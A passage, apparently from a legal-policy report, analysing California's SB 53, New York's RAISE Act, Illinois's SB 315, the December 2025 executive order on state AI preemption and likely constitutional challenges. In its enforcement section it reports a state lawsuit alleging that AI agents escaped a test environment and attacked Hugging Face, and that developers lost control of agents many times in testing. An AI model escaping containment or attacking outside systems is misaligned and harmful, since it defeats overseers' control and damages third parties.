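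The whistleblower rules are in a separate part of California law, the Labor Code, and protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish such an employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. An employee who sues must show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

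Penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a transparency report and disclose incidents, but it faces no civil penalty under the act for failing to do so.

### Federal equivalents and local ordinances

SB 53 lets developers satisfy its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if it is at least substantially equivalent to California's rule and is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that declares its intent to follow the designated standard complies with California's rule if it meets that standard, even if it never sends the federal report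 to the state. If it fails to meet the standard, it violates California law. A voluntary federal guideline could therefore become enforceable against developers that choose this option.

New York's final text has almost the same clause, but a developer that uses it must send New York a copy of each federal report at the same time. If a federal agency asked for incident reports within 72 hours, both states could designate that standard, and a developer could then meet both states' rules by sending the agency one report and New York a copy. If the agency allowed ten days, California could still designate the standard because its own deadline is 15 days, but New York probably could not because its deadline is 72 hours.

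The clause covers only incident reports. A developer would still have to publish the framework and transparency reports California requires, no matter how thorough a federal framework requirement was, unless Congress preempted those duties. Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must also recommend updates to the act's definitions and align them with federal definitions where that is consistent with the act's purposes.

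SB 53 also provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. California gives up nothing with this provision, since the Supremacy Clause has the same effect. The law's severability clause is more useful to the state because the framework and whistleblower rules could remain in force if a court struck down the incident rule.

California's act preempts any city or county law adopted since 1 January 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, cannot set its own framework requirements. Legislators who objected to Congress displacing state law evidently wanted a single rule within California, though they also enacted one.

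### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

The bill that New York legislators passed in June 2025 was stricter than SB 53 in several ways. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered some cheaper models trained on a larger model's output, a technique called *distillation*. A company was a "large developer", regardless of its revenue, if it had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such training.

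Large developers would have had to put "appropriate safeguards" in place, publish a safety protocol, give state officials a nearly unredacted copy on request, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill also barred them from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model's autonomous criminal conduct. The attorney general could have sought an injunction, as well as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

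Hochul signed this text on 19 December 2025, but she and legislative leaders had already agreed to change it. Such changes are called *chapter amendments* in New York, where the legislature passes the agreed revisions after the governor signs the bill. The signed version still used computing costs to decide who was covered, while the deal called for a $500 million revenue test, lower penalties and a new state office (Loring, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

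The amendment, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the June text and replaced it. Its definitions of frontier model, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident now match SB 53's. The change to a revenue test matters most for young companies with a lot of capital. A start-up that has spent $400 million on training but earned only $50 million last year, and has no large affiliates, would have had every duty under the June bill. Under the final act, it must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but it doesn't need a framework and, as in California, the penalty clause doesn't apply to it. A company with large revenues that trained its model for less than $100 million would have been exempt under the June bill but is now covered.

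The final act drops the June bill's ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk, along with its separate duty to have appropriate safeguards. These were the bill's only limits on what a developer could release, as opposed to what it had to write down and disclose. New York can now penalise a developer for releasing a dangerous model only if the release breaks the developer's own framework or another duty, such as the ban on misleading statements. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the penalty clause no longer mentions injunctions.

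New York's final act keeps the 72-hour deadline but applies it to fewer events. The June bill covered incidents that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. These included a model acting on its own without a user's request and the critical failure of a developer's technical controls. The final act covers the same four kinds of incident as California's law, but with a shorter deadline.

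New York added an office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, to receive the reports, and the office can make rules. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement identifying its owners and contacts. It must renew the statement at least every two years and pay a share of the cost of running the law. New York therefore still has a condition on deployment, but a company can meet it by filing the statement and paying its share. The act has no whistleblower section. Neither the June bill nor the amendment requires an annual independent audit, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists one among the act's requirements.

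### Why New York changed its bill

New York made most of the changes to match California's SB 53, which became law three months after New York's legislators voted in June 2025. The amendment copies SB 53 at length, including several of its legislative findings and its rule that a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* attributes the new reporting arrangements to alignment with California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. They nearly are, but New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them.

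The evidence for industry lobbying is weaker. AI companies presumably welcomed the loss of the deployment ban and a 90% cut in the maximum penalties, but New York would have ended up with roughly the same text by copying SB 53, which has no deployment ban and a $1 million cap. Where New York departed from California, it kept the 72-hour deadline, set a higher penalty for repeat violations, and made companies fund their own regulator. A law written to please developers would probably not have included these provisions. Companies may still have pushed for the California model as the milder of the two on offer, but the wording would not show that.

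The evidence that the threat of federal preemption influenced Hochul is mostly timing. She signed the bill eight days after President Trump signed the December 2025 order against state AI laws. In October, MultiState (2025), a firm that follows state legislation, had suggested that coordination between New York and California could strengthen both laws against preemption. Matching definitions weaken the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, which might help the states in Congress, but they wouldn't protect either law from an express preemption clause, which can displace matching statutes as easily as different ones. Legislators also kept a separate deadline, registration and fee, which would be odd if they mainly wanted to answer the patchwork complaint. The threat may well have influenced Hochul, but the text and the dates can't establish that it did.

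### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois enacted its own law despite the threat of preemption. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, almost seven months after the order. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists the bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan, and the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the law without criticizing it.

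The Illinois law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours. Large developers must also send the agency regular summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. Like California, Illinois protects whistleblowers and preempts local rules. Its preemption clause seems broader than California's, since Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as covering local regulation of AI in general.

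The Illinois act adds a requirement that large frontier developers hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the act. It also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that neither California nor New York has an equivalent. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, two years before the audits that California legislators considered and dropped would have begun. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the act's framework provisions belong to the same later phase.

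An audit addresses a weakness in the California model. The main rule there is that a developer must follow its own framework, but the state checks compliance only through the developer's own reports, whistleblowers, and outsiders who compare the published documents. An auditor with access to the company can also check commitments that leave no public trace, such as a promise to restrict which staff can reach a model's weights. The auditor will still measure the developer against the developer's own rules, and the developer will choose and presumably pay the auditor.

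Law firms disagree about what the Illinois statute means for companies. Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common state model emerging, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an addition to an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions fit, because one framework could probably satisfy all three states, but a developer that has an incident must meet two different deadlines and report to offices in three states.

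| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (final) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Closely follows the other two |
| Revenue line for the fuller duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow; review yearly | Same | Same |
| Transparency report | By the time of release | Same | Before release |
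| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Every three months, or a schedule the state accepts | Regularly |
| Incident report | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours in the same case | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
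| Registration and fees | None | Yes | Not a main feature |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office handles registration | Attorney general |
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |

### Enforcement so far

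Only SB 53 is in force as of early December 2026, and California's attorney general does not appear to have sued anyone under it. The public can't yet tell how many incidents developers have reported, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information about the reports each year, starting in January 2027.

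The most detailed public accusation came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. In September 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May, OpenAI had published the framework the law requires, which committed it to assessing each new model for four dangers (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assigning a risk tier from one to three for each danger. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but none of the three system cards gave any tiers.

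OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and said that the May document explains how its existing practices correspond to regulatory requirements. This answer is plausible for cyberattacks, where the older policy produced a published rating. It is much weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older policy does not assess. OpenAI could reply that it assigned the tiers privately and never promised to publish them. But a large developer must summarise its framework's catastrophic-risk assessments in each transparency report, so OpenAI might then have violated the law by leaving them out.

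Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it." If a court agreed with the group on all three releases and counted one violation for each, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. That is trivial for a company of its size, but a ruling would settle whether a published framework binds the company that wrote it as strictly as the statute's wording suggests.

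On 16 November 2026 California did sue OpenAI, over a different matter and under different laws. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company obstructed the state's investigation.

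The caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Neither the caption nor the opening paragraphs mention SB 53. The act might still come into the case indirectly, because the unfair competition law lets the attorney general base a claim on a company's violation of another law. Attorney General Rob Bonta's allegations include that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its internal policies. SB 53 penalises both kinds of conduct if they concern catastrophic risk or a developer's published framework.

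Bonta had good reasons to use the older laws. SB 53 provides for a capped civil penalty, while the suit asks for an injunction and for abatement, an order to remove the danger. SB 53's incident rule also fits the case poorly. Nobody is known to have died or been injured in the Hugging Face attack, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion, so the state would have had to argue that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's June 2025 bill had a broader list of incidents and would almost certainly have required a report within 72 hours, though the final RAISE Act probably would not have.

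The suit relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to every kind of business. A federal clause limited to AI-specific state laws would therefore preempt SB 53 but probably leave the suit alone. A clause covering any state law as applied to AI development could end both.

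## The executive order of December 2025 and the draft that named SB 53

Seven weeks after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Republican leaders in Congress tried again to stop states from regulating AI, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress regards this annual defence policy bill as essential, and members often attach unrelated measures to it. When the attempt failed in early December 2025, President Trump turned to an executive order. An early draft had singled out SB 53 for criticism, but the order he signed mentioned only Colorado's AI Act.

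### The defence-bill attempt

Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said on 17 November that the House was "looking at" putting a moratorium in the defence bill, as Lima-Strong reported in *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (2025). Trump endorsed the idea on social media the next day, writing "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill" and warning that China would otherwise catch up, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, led the campaign from the White House. Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would preempt state rules, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Insurance Journal (2025).

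The sponsors never published a text, and accounts of it conflict. According to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025), the proposal would have overridden most state AI laws without adding any federal rules. Bloomberg reported that some versions would have replaced those laws with a narrow set of federal standards. In a TechCrunch story that BusinessGhana republished as *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*, a source said negotiators were considering leaving states some authority over children's safety and transparency.

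An exemption for transparency laws could have saved SB 53, which consists mostly of duties to publish and report, but the provision's backers probably did not intend this. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that Sacks and Scalise wanted to stave off regulation in New York and California. The RAISE Act was then awaiting Governor Hochul's signature, so it was probably one of their targets.

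Democrats had enough votes to block the provision in the Senate, where it would have needed 60 votes. Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "a poison pill" and promised to block it. Senator Markey's office (2025) urged Democratic colleagues in a letter to oppose the whole defence bill. But the provision never reached a Senate vote, because senior members of the armed services committees, which write the bill, would not accept it.

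Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, called it a giveaway to Big Tech. Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chaired the House committee, objected on procedural grounds. The Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push* quotes him as saying that, by custom, Congress adds outside measures to the defence bill only when the "four corners" of the relevant committees agree, meaning the chair and the senior minority member in each chamber. AI falls mainly under the two commerce committees, whose senior Democrats, Cantwell and Pallone, had both fought the moratorium that summer. Under the custom Rogers described, either of them could keep preemption out of the bill.

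Opposition outside Congress again came from both parties. *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025) announced a letter to congressional leaders on 25 November. The Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas also objected.

On 2 December John Thune, the Senate majority leader, told reporters that "both sides are kind of dug in", according to the Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*. The same day Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, though he was still looking for another. Senator Josh Hawley replied, "Good. This is a terrible provision and should remain OUT," quoted in Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*. The final bill, which the House committee released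 the following Sunday, left preemption out, MeriTalk reported.

Members never voted on the provision, so its failure is even weaker evidence of their views on frontier-model laws than the 99 to 1 vote. Rogers's refusal mattered as much as anyone's, and he had not objected to preemption itself.

### The leaked draft

The White House had meanwhile drafted an executive order that would let it act without Congress. The six-page draft, dated 19 November and titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", reached several news organisations. It was marked "Deliberative / Predecisional / Draft" (Macias, 2025, *Trump administration eyes sweeping federal power over AI, draft order shows*). Transformer, a publication on AI policy, released the full text in Hashim's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. A White House official called discussion of possible orders "speculation".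 Reuters reported that the White House had put the draft on hold by 21 November. The White House revived the plan after the defence-bill attempt failed.

The draft's opening section criticised two state laws. It accused Colorado's AI Act of forcing developers to "embed DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) in their models. It called the other, a disclosure and reporting law that California had "recently enacted", "complex and burdensome" and "premised on the purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk. The draft does not give the California law's number, but the description fits SB 53.

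In the transcription published as *Rumored Trump EO*, the passage went on to blame "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for inciting "these laws". *Regulatory capture* means that companies shape regulation to their own advantage, so the suggestion was that somebody had stoked fear of AI to obtain rules that would hold back competitors. The accusation is at least recognisable as an account of SB 53, but it makes little sense for Colorado's act, which deals with hiring, lending and housing, not catastrophes.

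The draft was therefore the clearest statement so far that the White House objected to frontier-model laws themselves. In the summer, supporters of the moratorium had mostly complained about the number of different state laws and about "woke" rules. The drafters also rejected the premise of SB 53, that the risk is real enough to justify requiring companies to report on it.

### What changed before the signing

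Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14365, on 11 December. It has the same nine-section structure as the draft, and several sections are nearly identical. The table lists the main differences between the draft and the published order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

| | Draft of 19 November | Order of 11 December |
|---|---|---|
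| State laws criticised | California's frontier-model law and Colorado's AI Act | Colorado's AI Act |
| Laws the new Task Force must challenge | State AI laws | State AI laws inconsistent with the policy in section 2 |
| Laws Commerce must list | Those that conflict with the policy in section 1 | "Onerous" ones that conflict with the policy in section 2 |
| Grant recipients' promise not to enforce their AI laws | Lasts for any year in which they receive the money | Lasts for the grant's performance period |
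| State laws that the proposed federal statute must spare | None | Child safety, data centres, state procurement and use of AI, and other topics still to be settled |

The change from section 1 to section 2 matters for SB 53. Section 1 of the draft contained the attack on California and condemned two laws, one of which was SB 53. A Commerce official who had to list the laws that conflicted with "the policy set forth in section 1" could hardly have left it out. Section 2 of the signed order is a single sentence that commits the government to sustaining America's AI dominance through "a minimally burdensome national policy framework". An official could argue either that SB 53 conflicts with that policy or that it doesn't.

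The signed order also gives different reasons from the draft. It drops the references to capture and "subjective safety standards", and the claim that state legislatures had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills. The new objections are that a patchwork of state laws is especially hard on start-ups and that some states regulate beyond their borders. The order calls for a national framework that protects children, prevents censorship, respects copyright and safeguards communities, but does not include catastrophic risk among these aims. Webull reported that Sacks had promised, in a post before the signing, to protect a similar list, the "4 C's" of child safety, communities, creators and censorship.

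The exemptions are narrower than much of the discussion implied, because they limit only what Trump's advisers may propose to Congress. They do not cover the lawsuits, the Commerce list or the grant conditions, so the Justice Department could sue over a state child-safety law without breaching the order. Sacks said at the ceremony that the administration would not do this: "kids safety, we're going to protect" (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). That political promise does not appear in the order's enforcement sections.

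### The instruments and their reach

The order defines none of its terms, including "State AI law", whereas the previous summer's moratorium had a long list of definitions. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are both state AI laws in any ordinary sense, so whether each instrument applies to them depends on its other conditions.

Section 3 gave the Attorney General 30 days, until 10 January 2026, to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The Task Force may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that the law is otherwise unlawful "in the Attorney General's judgment". It can sue over laws on Commerce's list but need not wait for it. It must consult Sacks and other White House advisers about which laws to challenge.

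This wording is broad enough to cover a frontier-model law. The only limit is that the law must be inconsistent with the policy in section 2, and the officials bringing the case decide whether it is. The commerce argument resembles one that Andreessen Horowitz published in September 2025. In *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, Bullock (2025) notes that the firm used the RAISE Act, a frontier-model law, as an example. He expects the argument to fail against such laws, but section 3 permits the government to try it.

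Section 4 required the Commerce Department to publish, within 90 days (by 11 March 2026), an evaluation of existing state AI laws. The department had to identify "onerous" laws that conflict with the order's policy, as well as laws to refer to the Task Force. Two kinds of law had to be on the list in any case:

- laws that "require AI models to alter their truthful outputs";
- laws that "may compel AI developers or deployers to disclose or report information" in a way that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution.

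The second criterion fits SB 53 and the RAISE Act closely. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to suppress it, and most of SB 53's duties are to publish or report something. Colorado's act also compels disclosure, such as the notice a landlord must give to rejected applicants, but it imposes other duties too, including a duty of reasonable care. Without its disclosure duties, SB 53 would retain little beyond its whistleblower rules and a company's obligation to follow an unpublished framework.

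This ground applies, however, only if the compelled disclosure also violates the Constitution. To list SB 53 under it, Commerce would need at least a theory of why the law was unconstitutional. The word "may" perhaps lets the department act on a serious doubt.

The criterion on truthful outputs is a much worse fit, because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act tells a developer what its model should say. The drafters evidently had Colorado in mind, since section 1 accuses that state's act of forcing models to "produce false results". Applying the criterion to SB 53 would be a strained reading even on the best argument for it, which concerns refusals. Suppose a model could accurately explain how to make a dangerous virus, and its developer's published framework promises to train it to refuse. SB 53 requires the developer to keep that promise, so one could say that the state is requiring the model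 to withhold a true answer. But the developer chose the safeguard, the state would have accepted a different one, and a refusal isn't a false statement. Commerce would not need this reading, because it could list SB 53 under the disclosure criterion or simply call the law onerous.

The November draft called SB 53 "complex and burdensome", whereas Bullock regards it as light-touch. Under the order, the Secretary of Commerce decides whether the law is onerous, in consultation with Sacks and other advisers.

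Timing could also matter, because Commerce had to evaluate "existing" laws. By the 11 March deadline, Hochul had signed the RAISE Act but not its milder replacement, so the enacted version still banned releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Illinois had not yet enacted SB 315. Section 4 does not require Commerce to update the list, although the Task Force could still sue over a later law.

The first of Section 5's two funding measures required Commerce to issue a policy notice, also by 11 March, making states with listed onerous laws ineligible for "non-deployment" money under BEAD, the broadband grant programme. This is the money left after states have paid to build networks. Broadband Breakfast put it at $21 billion, about half of the whole programme. Under the Senate's final text in the summer, a state could avoid the moratorium by declining new money. The order instead threatens funds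 that Congress had already provided, and a state can stay eligible only by keeping off the list or changing its law.

The BEAD condition covers a frontier-model law only if Commerce lists it. Even then, the threat of losing money is weakest in the states that have such laws. Bullock quotes two conservative critics of the summer's moratorium, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who thought that "wealthy progressive states like California and New York can afford to take a pass". A smaller state with a large rural population would find it harder to give up the money. The condition could therefore do more to discourage such a state from copying SB 53 than to persuade California to repeal it.

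The second part of section 5 covers other grants. Federal agencies must assess whether they can make discretionary grants, which they have some freedom to award, depend on a state's AI laws. The order sets no deadline for this assessment. A state without a conflicting law would have to refrain from enacting one, and a state that already had one would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while using the grant. Far more money is involved than in BEAD. Bullock estimates that the federal government gives states and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it in discretionary grants.

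This provision also covers more laws than the BEAD condition. It applies to any state AI law that conflicts with the order's policy, "including" those that Commerce lists or the Task Force challenges. If Commerce left SB 53 off its list, another agency could still ask California to suspend the law in return for a grant.

Whether agencies may do this depends on the statute behind each grant. Bullock points to an earlier case in which the Department of Transportation, following another executive order, required states to help enforce immigration law to receive transport grants. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island held that the department had exceeded its powers, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's limits on spending conditions. A state that lost money over its AI law could make the same three arguments. Even if it won, it might have to wait years for the money, and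 Bullock thinks the prospect alone could deter some legislatures.

Section 6 comes closest to describing frontier-model laws. It requires the chairman of the FCC, the communications regulator, to open a proceeding on a possible "Federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models", which would preempt "conflicting" state laws. He has 90 days to do so, starting only when Commerce publishes its list. If Commerce had published on the last permitted day, the FCC would have had until 9 June 2026.

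Bullock presumes that the "conflicting" laws are transparency statutes such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The wording supports him, because SB 53 regulates the developers of *models*, while Colorado's act regulates systems by the decisions in which they are used. A federal standard of this kind could displace the duties to publish a framework, issue transparency reports and report incidents. It would be less likely to affect whistleblower protection, which is neither public reporting nor company disclosure. Much would also depend on what the FCC meant by "conflicting". If the federal standard were a minimum, a stricter state deadline would not conflict with it.

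FCC preemption is the tool that best fits frontier-model laws, but it has one of the weakest legal foundations because the FCC's powers concern communications services. Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption whom Bullock quotes, called the attempt to use the Communications Act against state AI laws "a Quixotic exercise in futility". The Biden administration had tried to impose reporting duties on frontier developers through the Defense Production Act, but the Commerce Department normally uses that power, and Bullock knew of no equivalent for the FCC. He suggested that the FCC and Sacks might instead draft a standard for Congress to enact. On 19 December, eight days after the order, nearly two dozen attorneys general asked the FCC in a letter not to issue preemptive AI rules, according to Sidley's *Unpacking the December 11, 2025 Executive Order*.

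An FCC standard on incident reports could also have had some effect in California without preemption if the state had chosen to accept it in place of its own rule, as SB 53 allows.

Section 7 gave the chairman of the FTC, the consumer-protection agency, until 11 March to issue a policy statement on how the federal ban on deceptive practices applies to AI models. The statement had to explain when that ban preempts state laws requiring "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". This is the same idea as the first Commerce criterion, and it does not cover SB 53 or the RAISE Act for the same reason. Section 7 also has no counterpart to the disclosure criterion, so it is further from covering frontier-model laws than any other instrument in the order. Bullock had not seen anyone use the FTC Act against state discrimination laws before. Under President Biden, the agency had taken nearly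 the opposite position, warning companies that selling or using racially biased algorithms would break the act.

Finally, section 8 requires Sacks and the President's science adviser to write a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal framework that preempts conflicting state AI laws, and sets no deadline. The recommendation has no legal force, but it is the only one of these instruments that seeks legislation from Congress, which could displace SB 53 and the RAISE Act entirely.

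Nothing in section 8 protects those two laws. The exemption for "AI compute and data center infrastructure" plainly refers to facilities rather than to models trained in them, even though both statutes define a frontier model by the computing used to train it. The open-ended exemption for "other topics as shall be determined" would let the advisers exempt frontier-model laws without a new order, but it doesn't require them to, and the order leaves unclear who decides.

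### What officials said, and why SB 53 might have disappeared

Sacks had criticised SB 53 publicly in the autumn, before the draft leaked. According to MeriTalk, he said on the *All-In* podcast that a "regulatory frenzy" in the states was encouraging "woke AI" and would hurt start-ups, and he pointed to the new laws in California and Colorado. As in the draft, he made the same complaint about a law on catastrophic risk and a law on discrimination.

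He was more guarded after the signing. In a Bloomberg interview on 12 December, he said the administration had designed the lawsuit provision for the most burdensome regulations. He singled out Colorado but was unsure whether the government would challenge California or New York (Insurance Journal, 2025). In Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'*, he again used Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination as his example of unnecessary regulation.

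His view of the underlying risk had apparently not changed. On 16 December he told The Hugh Hewitt Show that he was "personally not that worried that AI is going to be this catastrophic technology", though he understood that many people feared it. This is milder than "purely speculative suspicion", but it expresses similar doubt about the risk.

At the signing, Trump himself went beyond Colorado and named California, New York and Illinois. According to IAPP's *As US President Trump signs state AI executive order, legal questions remain*, he spoke of "hostile actors" with onerous laws. He said that companies could not be expected to obtain 50 approvals from 50 states and that "they have to come to one source". But SB 53 does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Neither did the version of the RAISE Act then on Hochul's desk, although it would have prohibited some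 releases.

Other figures from that week were also imprecise. At the ceremony, Sacks said state legislatures had more than 1,000 bills, of which over 100 had passed. The next day Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said over 1,000 state regulations were already on the books, according to New India Abroad's *White House will work with Congress on single framework for AI*. That was up to ten times too high by Sacks' count. Neither number shows how many of the laws concern frontier models. When Trump signed the order, California's SB 53 was the only frontier-model law that a governor had signed.

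California's leaders assumed that the order covered SB 53 even though it did not name the law. On the day of the signing, the California Governor's Office's *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) listed the state's frontier-model rules first among laws under threat. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said that if the administration tried to enforce the order, "we will see them in court".

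No official appears to have explained publicly why the passage on SB 53 disappeared, so the reason can only be inferred. The White House may have wanted an argument that more Republicans could support. It had just lost a fight in which governors and attorneys general from its own party opposed it, and the final text is more conciliatory than the draft throughout. Colorado's act was easy to criticize because even the governor who signed it had wanted to be rid of it. To attack SB 53, the President would have had to argue that catastrophic risk was imaginary, which is harder to defend and would have drawn attention to the least "woke" of the laws.

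Legal caution is another possible reason for leaving SB 53 out of the order. By mid-December Sacks was not sure the government would sue California, and naming the law would have created an expectation of a lawsuit.

A decision to leave frontier-model laws alone is the least likely explanation, because the signed order kept the disclosure criterion and the FCC proceeding almost word for word, and those were the two provisions in the draft that best fit SB 53.

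## Whether a court would strike down SB 53 or the RAISE Act

Congress has not displaced the frontier-model laws, but a court could still strike them down under the Constitution. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have brought a constitutional challenge to SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, so any forecast has to rest on rulings about other laws, which cover subjects such as pork, social media, climate reports and AI training data. Those rulings are less favourable to the states on free speech than on interstate trade.

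### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that states may not obstruct that commerce, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject, a rule known as the *dormant Commerce Clause*. In *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) asked three appellate lawyers how the rule applies to state AI laws. One of them, Paul Mezzina, says it has three branches, which limit discrimination against other states' businesses, regulation of conduct in other states, and undue burdens on interstate trade.

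The ban on discrimination is the least disputed branch and the least useful to a challenger. New Jersey, for example, could not close its landfills to rubbish from other states. Neither frontier-model law does anything similar, since both apply the same computing and revenue thresholds to every developer. California's law falls heavily on Californian companies such as OpenAI. New York's act probably burdens mostly out-of-state companies, but that alone doesn't make it discriminatory. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on oil producers running petrol stations in Maryland, even though every affected producer was from out of state. Gibson Dunn found no evidence that the major state AI laws discriminate in their wording, purpose or effect.

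The third branch is *Pike balancing*, named after *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). A court strikes down a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. In *Pike*, Arizona had ordered a melon grower to pack its fruit in the state so that the boxes would carry Arizona's name, and the grower would have had to build a packing plant costing about $200,000. Mezzina thinks judges mostly look for warning signs, such as a severe burden with a far-fetched justification. Iowa once banned the 65-foot lorries that neighbouring states allowed, so hauliers had to drive around the state or reload onto smaller vehicles. The Supreme Court didn't believe Iowa's claim that the ban made its roads safer.

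The leading modern case is *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs confined in ways it considered cruel. Most of the affected farms were in other states, and their owners argued that California was in effect regulating farming in Iowa and North Carolina. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because its practical effect is to control business elsewhere.

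The justices also upheld the law under *Pike*, by five to four, but the majority didn't agree on the reasons. Four justices thought the burden wasn't substantial, since producers could change their methods or stop selling in California. The other five thought it could be, but one of them, Justice Barrett, still voted for California because she didn't think a court could weigh that burden against the law's moral benefits. Mezzina says it is unclear which view lower courts must follow.

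### One state's rules for a model sold everywhere

A challenger's best argument starts from the fact that a frontier developer can't realistically build a model one way for California and another way for other states. A pork producer can run a separate production line for California, but a developer trains one model and sells it nationwide. SB 53's framework covers decisions made during that process, including how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models and uses them internally.

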